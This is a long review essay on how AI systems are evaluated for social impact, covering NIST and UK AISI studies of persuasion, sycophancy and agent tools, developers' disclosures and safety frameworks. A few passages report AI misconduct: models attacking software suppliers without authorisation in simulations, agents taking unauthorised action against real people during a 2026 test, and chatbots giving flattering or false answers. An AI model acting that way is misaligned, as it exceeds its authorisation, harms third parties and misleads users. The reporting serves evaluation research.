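CIRCLE differs from the TEVV-Athlon mainly in its first stage. Both methods set goals before choosing a test, but NIST leaves the goals to the organisation, whereas Schwartz and colleagues draw them from people outside the technical team. A school using NIST's method might evaluate how many hours of marking the chatbot saves. With CIRCLE, it would also have to find out what worried teachers and students, and address those worries in its final report. CIRCLE's last stage also goes further than ARIA, whose participants used each application only briefly.

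CIRCLE promises results that evaluators can compare across sites while keeping local detail, but this will be hard to achieve. Two schools may both worry about over-reliance, but one may mean that students copy answers and the other that teachers stop preparing lessons. Using a shared definition would lose some of what each school told the evaluators, but without one the two results would measure different things. The classroom example is invented, so it cannot show how well the method handles this problem.

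Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the work may be beyond many individual teams. An organisation would need to consult people, design its own measures, and run long studies with large, varied groups. They call for shared tools and support, which a public body could provide more easily than a single school. NIST has published some of the instructions, but a school would still have to find evaluators, participants and money.

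## 2025–2026: What the British institute and its partners tested

By 2026, NIST was mostly publishing instructions for other organisations that wanted to test AI with people. UK AISI ran such studies itself, with far more participants than the ARIA pilot. The table lists its main published studies of how people and organisations use AI. We sorted the studies into Weidinger and colleagues' three layers ourselves.

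| Subject | Evidence | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| What makes AI persuasive | 76,977 people in conversation with 19 models | Human interaction |
| AI against expert persuaders | 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations | Human interaction |
| Political research with chatbots | Survey of nearly 2,500 voters; two randomised trials | Human interaction |
| Emotional use of AI | Survey of 2,028 people; posts in an online community | Human interaction |
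| Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear | 440 prompts sent to three models | Capability |
| Tools for AI agents | 177,436 published tools | Systemic impact |

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The institute's largest experiments were about politics. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025 to discuss a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

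Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to find out why some models persuade better than others. Size made only a modest difference. They estimate that training a model with ten times the computing power adds 1.6 percentage points to its effect on opinions. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, which OpenAI had refined differently after the main training, were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring the argument to the participant added only 0.4 points. Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive.

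The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the small model took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities, so a regulator who watched only the largest models would miss this one. But the second model was a retrained GPT-4o, so the experiment does not show that a small model could reach this effect alone.

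Making the chatbots more persuasive made them somewhat less accurate. A model with web search rated 81% of their 466,769 checkable claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A plausible explanation is that a chatbot told to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling one model to make up information did not make it more convincing.

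About 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. But all the participants had signed up for a paid study, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would keep up such a demanding conversation outside a study like this.

### Debaters and fundraisers against AI

An opinion shift of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) therefore compared AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants typed messages to a partner who argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, and the researchers did not tell them whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

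| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the positions, had three weeks' notice, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them attended two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose by one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

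The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to do so, whereas the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

This may be the study's most useful result for a tester who takes the sociotechnical view. Limiting the length and speed of the model's answers reduced its influence by about four points, with no change to the model or its goal. A company could set such limits for political conversations without retraining the model. However, the experiment restricted length and speed together, so it can't show which matters, and users who want long answers quickly would dislike both restrictions.

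The chat design also limited the humans, who could not paste in text or start typing while they waited for a reply. These restrictions kept AI-written messages out of the comparison, but a campaigner with a file of prepared answers might have done better without them. The result applies only to typed conversations with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may respond differently to somebody they know, or to a voice or face.

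The study also provides evidence on how often users notice that something is wrong, a question the ARIA pilot left open. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. A developer who relied on user complaints to find false claims would therefore miss most of them.

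In the last experiment, the researchers measured an action instead of an opinion. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some had first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The sums were small and came from money the participants had only just received, but the experiment went further than NIST's pilot, which had stopped at asking people what they intended to do.

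The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what participants did with a new £1 about four and a half months later. A single conversation evidently has little lasting effect, but people who use chatbots have many, and Hackenburg and colleagues want further research on whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

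### Elections and companionship in ordinary use

Researchers instructed the models in these experiments to persuade, but voters who ask a chatbot about party policies normally don't. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises research on this ordinary use. In a survey, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters.

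The institute then compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who searched the internet themselves. Both groups ended up believing more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. The institute calls its evidence early and notes that other studies disagree. If the result holds, it is consistent with the persuasion experiments, because a chatbot can inform voters or give them false claims depending on the setting and its instructions. A single score for its effect on democracy would therefore make little sense.

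To study emotional reliance, the institute surveyed 2,028 people chosen to match the UK census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. These figures measure use and are of little use for estimating harm, because the 33% includes both someone who once asked a chatbot how to make up with a friend and someone who talks to one every night.

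The institute looked for signs of dependence in a CharacterAI Reddit community of about 2.5 million people. When the companion app stopped working on 10 June 2025, posts rose to more than 30 times their usual number. Many people described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. An outage is useful to study because it takes the app away from everyone at once, including people who would never volunteer to give it up for an experiment.

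The surge also supports only limited conclusions. Posts rose from the usual rate of about 33 an hour to a peak of roughly 1,000, in a community of millions, and the people who post during an outage are probably the ones who mind most. Users complain when any popular service fails, so the institute could have compared these posts with those about an online game's outage to see how much of the distress was particular to companionship.

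The UK AI Security Institute says it also ran large randomised trials in this area, and it lists trials of emotional dependence among its methods. But its December report includes figures only from the survey and the online posts. A developer that wanted to set a limit on dependence would need to know what share of users a product harms, which a survey of use and a count of posts can't show.

### A test of sycophancy without users

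In *Ask Don't Tell*, an April 2026 summary, the UK AI Security Institute says sycophancy matters because a growing number of people ask chatbots for advice on health, relationships and careers, and may hear only what they seem to want to hear. The experiment itself did not involve users.

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, wrote 40 yes-or-no questions without a clear answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They reworded each question as statements of the same idea, some neutral and some from a person who believed it or was convinced of it. They sent the resulting 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two models graded the replies from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

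Questions produced almost no sycophancy. Statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the sycophancy scale, and the models agreed more when the user sounded more certain. This suggests a simple remedy in which the model turns the user's statement into a question before answering. The researchers compared this with a direct instruction not to be sycophantic, using estimates on a statistical scale where lower means less sycophantic.

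| What the model received | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The statement, with no remedy | 1.13 |
| An instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| An instruction to rephrase the statement as a question, then answer | 0.16 |
| A question that another model had already rephrased | −0.55 |

The comparison between phrasings is convincing because the content stayed the same. The absolute scores are less trustworthy because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both graders and subjects, and Claude gave much higher sycophancy scores than GPT-5 did. Most topics were also matters of opinion, so a reply could be sycophantic without misleading anyone.

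This model-centric test shows that phrasing changes the answer, and it is easy enough to repeat on every new model, but it doesn't show how the change affects a person. Someone who writes that they are convinced their partner is cheating may take a balanced answer as a sign that the chatbot didn't listen, and go back to one that agrees. A trial in which people brought their own problems could measure such effects.

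*Updates on AISI's work*, the UK AI Security Institute's running list of its publications, includes RealityTest, a June 2026 benchmark that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI. Its questions reflect how real users ask about this, in five languages and in both text and speech. This makes the inputs more realistic, though no users take part.

### Agent tools and the thin systemic layer

Of the six studies in the first table, only *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) belongs mainly to the systemic layer. It examined what developers equip AI agents to do. An agent can act only through tools, which are small programs that let it read a file, send an email or make a payment. Developers publish many of these tools in bundles called servers, which follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Stein collected the tools that developers published on two public sites between November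 2024 and February 2026 and sorted them with a language model. Monthly download figures were available for about a quarter of them.

Tools for software development made up 67% of the total. At the start, 27% of downloads were of tools that change something, such as by editing a file or clicking a button on a website, and most of the rest were of tools that only read or analysed information. Sixteen months later, that share had risen from 27% to 65%. Much of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These are harder to supervise than a tool with one purpose, because a click can download either a report or a virus.

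Monitoring new tools for AI agents can show a government what agents may soon do on a large scale, while it still has time to prepare. For example, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built the same function into their chatbots.

Payments were the test case. The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about 34-fold. Public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold in number over the same period, so payment tools may only have kept pace with overall growth. The absolute number still matters to a financial regulator because cryptocurrency transfers are hard to reverse.

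A download is weak evidence of use. A programmer who installs a bundle of 20 tools may use one of them or none, but the calculation counts all 20. The count also includes automatic installations on new machines, but often misses ready-made connections inside a chatbot. Stein calls the figures a proxy and warns that they may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. The study also covers only the supply of tools, so it cannot show whether an agent's payments went wrong, who lost money, or whether a bank changed its checks as a result.

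Testing at the systemic layer is therefore limited, partly by choice. The UK AI Security Institute explains in its Trends Report that it looks for social effects "closely coupled with capability progress" rather than "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". This suits the institute, whose main expertise is in models, but the harms that Weidinger and colleagues assigned to the systemic layer are diffuse almost by definition. The institute itself wrote in mid-2025 that the greatest risks of new technologies rarely come from the technology itself, and that reliable data on how different sectors use advanced AI were lacking.

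In February 2026, the institute published a pilot study, run with the government's new Future of Work Unit, on how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks. Because the study looks at tasks, it belongs to the human interaction layer. To learn what happens to jobs, the unit would also need to track how employers use the time saved.

### Reports on named models

The UK AI Security Institute is better known for testing new models, often before the public can use them. In April 2026, it published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. The institute's main findings were further progress in capture-the-flag challenges and a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to get past a computer's defences to find a hidden piece of text. In the simulations, it has to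 string many such steps together across a network.

These measure what a model can do to computers, with no users involved. In similar reports from 2026, the institute assessed the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, with CAISI, those of the Chinese model Kimi K3. It also found that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

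The subjects tested follow UK AISI's research agenda, which describes tests before deployment for hacking, autonomy and help with crime. For the crime tests, the institute sent models many reworded requests, such as how to embezzle money without alerting the auditors. Another model graded each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that these tests measured only willingness to help, and only in a single text exchange.

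The institute published its persuasion results separately, although the 2026 paper also names the models it used. Participants' fees need not prevent the institute from measuring persuasion before a release. At about £12 an hour, 1,000 conversations of 14 minutes cost roughly £2,800, plus the time people spend on questionnaires, and a test of the AI alone would not require recruiting world champions as human persuaders. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, since a thousand people would be using a product the company had not yet announced. Time is also an obstacle, since fieldwork for the four experiments against human persuaders ran from October 2025 to May 2026, and developers seldom wait that long.

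Some of the UK AI Security Institute's misuse research involves human participants. In one uplift study, the institute asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's success rate would have been 54%. The institute can therefore run experiments with people on dangerous subjects as well as social ones. However, its Trends Report does not name the models, so readers cannot link this result to a particular product or release.

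### Who acted on the results

In its research agenda, UK AISI names three ways its work can have an effect: informing governments, shaping international standards, and helping developers improve their models. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* also promises that the findings will inform policy decisions, but a promise does not reach the decision level on the five-level scale of adoption.

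The agent study has an unusually direct link to a regulator. UK AISI developed the monitor in collaboration with the Bank of England, whose staff helped to make it useful for spotting trends in agent payments. Stein suggests that authorities could use the figures to decide whom to interview and which companies to ask for usage data. Guiding further inquiry in this way is probably the right use for evidence based on downloads.

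The sycophancy study suggests the change that developers could most easily make and track. A company could add one sentence to its chatbot's system prompt telling it to rephrase statements as questions, then publish its own scores from before and after. The persuasion findings are harder to act on, because a company that capped the length of political replies would have to decide which conversations are political, and users could move to a competitor.

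UK AISI does not share most transcripts of its persuasion experiments with outsiders, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. The 2025 experiments support the concern about training, since the model that picked the most convincing replies had learned from such conversations. As a result of the policy, other researchers can check the calculations but not most of the dialogues behind them.

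During a routine hacking test in 2026 that was meant to involve only a model, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed the incident and, on 1 October, described changes to the security of its test environment. It later examined why the model Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through a software supplier.

### Joint tests abroad and Singapore's pilot

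In July 2025, UK AISI published an exercise on how to test agents, run jointly with similar bodies in other countries. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Leaks are the closest of these to everyday use, because an agent can cause one without an attacker, for example by attaching the wrong customer's file to an email.

The group behind this cooperation began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By February 2026, it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its British and American members had also dropped "safety" from their names. "Measurement, Evaluation and Science" describes methods, and is broad enough to include trials with patients as well as benchmarks. "Advanced AI" is more restrictive, since it suggests a focus on the most capable models rather than the simpler software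 that ranks job applicants or flags benefit claims.

The network's published work in 2026 has also focused on method. In February, before the summit in India, it set out points of agreement and open questions on evaluation. Its members met in Seoul in July to continue outlining good practice. Shared practices can make results from different countries easier to compare, but they cannot require any institute to recruit participants, which depends on its budget and remit.

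In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations that used generative AI applications with companies that specialise in testing them. The Ada Lovelace Institute had urged UK AISI to take a similar approach and test products where people use them.

A test of the underlying model leaves out much of what an application contains. If a hospital uses AI to summarise patients' records, a tester can check it with the hospital's own documents, instructions and filters, and discover that it drops allergies recorded in an unusual format. Nobody could find this fault before the model's release, because the application did not exist yet. But the hospital must include its doctors in the test to learn whether a tired doctor would notice the missing allergy.

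## 2025–2026: Evidence on organisations that adopted the frameworks

Most organisations that use or build AI never take part in a government test, so the effect of the frameworks depends largely on what those organisations do themselves. F. H. Kolo's 2025 work on mid-sized companies suggests that more of them know NIST's framework than have adopted it. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) start from this gap, without giving figures for it, and ask why an organisation might understand the framework, apply it and still not reduce any risk.

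### A simulated bank follows the NIST framework

Simons and Broniatowski had a language model, GPT-5.5, play four people at a consumer lender: a senior executive, an executive in charge of one line of business, a middle manager, and the "system owner", who works closest to the AI system. Each dealt with two systems. The first, a conventional model, scores the risk of lending to an applicant. The second, a copilot built on a large language model, helps underwriters, the staff who decide on loans.

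The researchers gave each role three problems with each system: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a legally protected group, and staff who had come to rely on the system too much. GPT-5.5 received the text of NIST's framework and answered every combination of role, system and problem five times. A language model then scored the 120 answers.

All 120 answers earned full marks for understanding the role and turning the framework into suitable tasks. The scorer then judged whether these tasks had "governance value", meaning that they helped the organisation notice a problem, assign responsibility, make a decision or correct something. Of the 120 answers, 57 fully met this standard, and 22 of those also plausibly explained how the risk would fall.

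Differences in authority explain most of the first drop. All 30 answers from the senior executive had governance value, compared with 18 from the line executive, 6 from the middle manager and 3 from the system owner. An executive can pause a system or pay for repairs. A system owner may be the first to see that underwriters accept the copilot's suggestions without reading them, but has to persuade someone else to act.

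The type of system mattered more for the second drop.

| Answers that fully met the standard, out of 60 | Risk-scoring model | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Governance value | 27 | 30 |
| The framework fits the system as people use it | 60 | 33 |
| Plausible reduction of risk | 17 | 5 |

An answer counted as reducing risk only if it included a mechanism that would make harm less likely or less serious. The lender can move the scoring model's threshold or check its scores for disparities. The copilot may cause harm through the facts its summaries emphasise or when underwriters copy its reasoning into a refusal letter, and no single setting controls either. When the framework fitted the copilot only partly, none of the 19 answers with governance value also counted as reducing risk.

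The answers about overreliance on the copilot are the most troubling, because this is the kind of problem the sociotechnical view is supposed to catch. The simulated staff could describe the problem but had no convincing way to fix it. The framework fitted the system fully in 16 of 20 answers, and the work had governance value in 7, but it did not reduce the risk in any of them.

No real employees took part, and Simons and Broniatowski do not claim to predict what real staff would do. Their statistical tests treat repeated answers from GPT-5.5 as independent draws, so the very small p-values show that the model answers differently in different roles but are not evidence about lenders. Executives' advantage is also partly built into the scoring, because an answer could do well only if it reached someone with the power to act.

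Simons and Broniatowski consider the test conservative because the simulated staff knew unusually well who could decide what. This argument is only partly convincing, because a real middle manager may know fewer rules but have a friend in the compliance department to call, and a written answer to a prompt will seldom include that kind of informal help. The study is best read as a list of places where a company should look for problems.

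Their advice to NIST follows from the same diagnosis. They want guidance to name, for each activity, the decision it should improve, who interprets the result, who has authority to act and what that person can change. For example, a lender that tracked how often underwriters overrule the copilot would also have to decide which executive receives the figure and what to do if it falls to almost zero.

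### What developers report when they release a model

Evidence about companies comes mainly from what they publish. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They scored how much detail each gave on seven topics. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result properly. For energy and money, they adapted the scale to cover disclosures such as the hardware used.

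The table combines their quarterly averages for release reports into years, weighted by the number of models.

| Topic (score from 0 to 3) | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | January–September 2025 (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
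| Energy use and emissions | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Financial cost | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Reporting on energy fell most steeply, and only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators. Some of the decline could come from a changing mix of companies, since many more developers were releasing models by 2024. But Reuel and colleagues also found a decline across successive models from the same company. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release. The researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

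In the last quarter of the data, July to September 2025, the average across all topics improved from 0.28 to 0.66, and the average for bias from 0.32 to 1.09. That quarter included only 11 models, so a few thorough reports could account for the change.

Outside evaluations scored 2.64 on average, against 0.77 for developers, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for work on the seven topics, so a study that ignored a topic would rarely have been included in the sample for that topic, whereas a developer's report received a zero for every topic it left out. The gap in coverage is still real, and outsiders cannot close all of it. A university can test a model for bias, but only the developer knows how much electricity training used or what it paid the people who labelled the data.

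The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models in September 2025. One said that evaluations tend to happen only if they help sell the product, affect business figures, "or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company played down bias because of the political climate. Another said that bias is "very contextual" and that no evaluations for it exist. This is a weak excuse, because outside researchers have published many, but it shows how the sociotechnical view can become a reason to test less. If harm depends on context, a developer can leave the testing to whoever deploys the model, and the deployer may assume that the developer has already done it.

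Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society that appear only after deployment, such as loss of trust or growing inequality, so their figures cannot show how many developers studied users. Developers reported little even on the topics that were included, though they could have done so without recruiting participants.

### The same advice for different users

A release report usually gives one safety score for everyone. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) examined how much safety varies among the users that score covers. They based general questions about health and money on Reddit posts and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at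 once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer twice on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once with the client's profile. Without the profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). With it, scores stayed at 5 or rose to 6 for clients of low vulnerability, but fell to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. For clients of medium vulnerability, scores fell by about a point for health and hardly at all for finance.

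The drop is easy to understand, because advice to put all spare money into paying off a loan may suit someone with a steady salary but leave a person with a chronic illness unable to pay for the next prescription.

Developers cannot count on users to supply the missing context. Kempermann and colleagues asked regular chatbot users which facts about their situation they would mention, and asked professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. Adding one, three or five facts from either selection to the questions did not fully close the gap between the two ratings.

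The size of the drop is less certain than its direction, because the researchers did not check o3's ratings against human experts' ratings. A model that reads a long list of hardships may lower its score for almost any answer. To test this, the researchers could have a financial adviser write a careful reply for each vulnerable client and see whether o3 marks those replies down too.

This is still model-centric testing, since nobody received the advice or acted on it. But it adds some context to the test at modest expense, without an ethics committee or weeks of fieldwork. A developer that says it cannot afford to study users could still test for different kinds of users instead of a single average one.

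### What developers' safety frameworks cover

Unlike release reports, which describe past tests, safety frameworks contain promises about future ones. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve developers published frameworks on how they would manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

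Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54%. SaferAI, which did the rating, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

The review covers deployment, but mainly safeguards against misuse, such as filters and monitoring for harmful requests. No criterion covers whether a developer has tried its model with ordinary users. The two closest criteria, on finding new kinds of risk after release and on adding them to the company's plans, together make up 1.25% of the total score. Nine of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on finding such risks, while Meta and Cohere scored 50%. Ten scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside the model, which could include changes in who uses it.

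Developers did much better on rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. Those rules are for dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and few cover harm from ordinary use. The EU's code of practice also largely leaves such harm to developers' judgment.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only documents, so a careful company with a short framework could score worse than a careless one with a long framework. They note that xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers normally report them.

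### The argument that adoption stayed rhetorical

Critics can combine this evidence into an argument that organisations adopted the sociotechnical view in name only. Written out in full, it has these premises:

1. Frameworks and company documents state that risk depends on who uses a system and in what setting.
2. An organisation that acted on this would study users or places of use, and would let the results affect its decisions.
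3. Most adopters have published few such studies and hardly any such decisions.
4. What they publish is a fair guide to what they do.
5. Nothing else, such as a lack of time or methods, explains the gap.

Nobody disputes that the documents contain this language. Acting on it would usually require studies of how AI systems are used, though a capability test alone can sometimes rule out a danger.

In the published record, the claim that studies are missing is better supported for developers than for governments. NIST's ARIA pilot and the British persuasion experiments contradict the view that nothing changed. The evidence on developers is more indirect than it looks, because Reuel and colleagues left out user studies and Stelling and colleagues did not ask about them.

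Publications can also mislead as a guide to practice, because companies seldom release the usage data they hold and some run user studies for commercial reasons. However, the interviews by Reuel and colleagues suggest that at least some of the missing studies were never done. Regulators and customers also cannot rely on a study that is kept secret, even if it is good.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a stronger version of the argument in *Unsafe at any AUC*, drawing on research into industrial disasters. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups.) Like Weidinger and colleagues, they hold that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. For example, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, the pilots were not told, and fatal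 crashes followed. A developer makes a similar mistake when it treats a benchmark score as proof that a hospital can safely use its model.

On this account, more testing would not be enough. Kroll and colleagues ask what use a voluntary bias test or security audit is if managers routinely release products that fail it. They cite Silicon Valley Bank, whose own stress test showed that rising interest rates threatened its bonds. The bank changed the assumptions in its risk model and collapsed about two and a half years later. A company could likewise pay for an excellent field test and then dismiss the result.

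They are equally wary of documentation, which can help people spot and discuss risks but can also become a routine that only appears to control them. They treat its effect as an open question that has to be studied in each setting.

Their best counterexample comes from the technology industry. Engineers who keep large websites running often work with an "error budget", an amount of failure that managers accept in advance. Once a service has used it up, new features have to wait. Managers can usually overrule this, but doing so is deliberately difficult and leads to a formal review. An AI company could apply the same rule to dangerous advice that people follow in a trial.

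Kroll and colleagues admit that error budgets work partly because unreliable websites cost their owners money. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests in both the short and the long term, they think the pressure has to come from outside the company, such as from regulation. The ACLU said much the same about NIST's framework in 2022.

But they mostly start from disasters and look back for causes such as haste, suppressed warnings and bad incentives. Many organisations have these faults and never suffer a catastrophe, so the disasters alone don't show how much each fault raises the risk. It is also too easy to dismiss any test as a ritual once something has gone wrong. A fair critic would say beforehand which test result should stop a product, then check whether it did.

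### Time, methods and the missing comparison

The frameworks may need years to take effect, at least for new kinds of tests. The results of NIST's own pilot came out only in November 2025, so companies that wait for a proven method have not had long to copy one.

Release reports scored 1.71 for energy use in 2022 but only 0.23 in 2025. Slow adoption does not explain this fall, because scores should then have started low and risen. The 2022 score shows that the methods existed and that at least some companies were willing to use them. Those who say the frameworks need more time would have a stronger case if they set a date, such as 2028, the deadline for NIST's review of the framework. If developers still publish few studies of users by then, asking for more time will be a weak defence.

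Another defence is that effects on society are hard to measure repeatably because they differ from one place of use to the next. Official standards reflect this difficulty. In its 2024 plan for AI standards, NIST noted that the main international committee had few projects on measurement and none on monitoring the societal outcomes of deployed systems.

Effects such as unemployment or declining trust are the hardest to measure because they have many causes. Interactions between a person and a chatbot are much easier to study. For example, other researchers could repeat the persuasion experiments with a new model. Some of the missing information needs hardly any measurement, such as how many people moderated a developer's data and what it paid them. The difficulty of measurement therefore excuses only some of the gaps.

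The strongest objection to the critics is that nobody knows what companies would have done without the frameworks, which may have slowed a decline in testing that commercial pressure and the change of policy in Washington were causing anyway. Defenders face the same problem. Even if a company uses NIST's vocabulary, it may have tested its hiring tool with store managers because of a lawsuit or a demanding customer rather than because of NIST.

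### Measuring what a standard changes

NIST commissioned a report on evaluating AI standards with the methods economists use to estimate what would have happened without an intervention. The report, Lane (2026), *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, begins with a "theory of change", a written account of how a standard is supposed to work. This account links inputs such as experts' time to activities such as drafting, then to the published document, its adoption, and finally goals such as faster innovation or more trustworthy systems. Lane wants the people who write, use or are affected by a standard to agree on this account early, so that evaluators know what to measure at each step.

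Lane then asks for a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. Comparing adopters with other companies is not enough, because companies that volunteer for a standard may have been more careful from the start. Lane's suggested remedies include difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed.

Take makers of hiring software, with invented figures for the share that test their product with real hiring managers.

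| | Before the standard | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that adopted it | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
| Companies that did not | 5% | 15% | +10 points |

Adopters improved by 20 points and the other companies by 10, so the standard's estimated effect is the difference, 10 points. Looking only at adopters would suggest an effect of 20 points, and comparing the two groups afterwards would suggest 15. The estimate of 10 is right only if adopters would have improved as much as the other companies without the standard. If they adopted it because they were already planning more tests, the estimate is too high. If the other companies also read the standard and borrowed ideas from it, the estimate is too low.

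Evaluators also have to decide who counts as an adopter. Lane suggests measuring adoption through downloads and purchases, citations, surveys, and checks of whether companies' published material is consistent with the standard. These measures are practical, but under most of them a company that had changed only its wording could count as an adopter. To measure adoption of the sociotechnical view, evaluators would need to ask companies for their test protocols, the number of participants, and whether any result changed a product.

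Lane's report proposes an approach that nobody had yet applied to AI standards. It covers formal standards that recognised bodies approve by consensus, so applying it to NIST's voluntary framework would take some adaptation. That framework would also be hard to evaluate now. NIST released it two months after ChatGPT, when companies were changing their use of AI for many other reasons, and good records of how they tested before 2023 may not exist. For this reason, Lane recommends collecting data before a standard takes effect.

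The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment offers a better opportunity, because many exempt companies will use software similar to that of covered organisations. Researchers could survey both groups during 2027, before the duty applies, ask how many tried a system with staff or affected people before buying it, and repeat the survey two years later. The groups differ in many ways, so the researchers would need data from several earlier years to check that testing had been changing at a similar pace in both.

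Such a survey need not cost much. Lane notes that randomised trials can be extremely expensive, whereas evaluations that use existing data can be quite cheap. For comparison, a US task force recommended spending $5 million a year on outside evaluation of a national AI research programme, a little over 1% of the programme's proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years.
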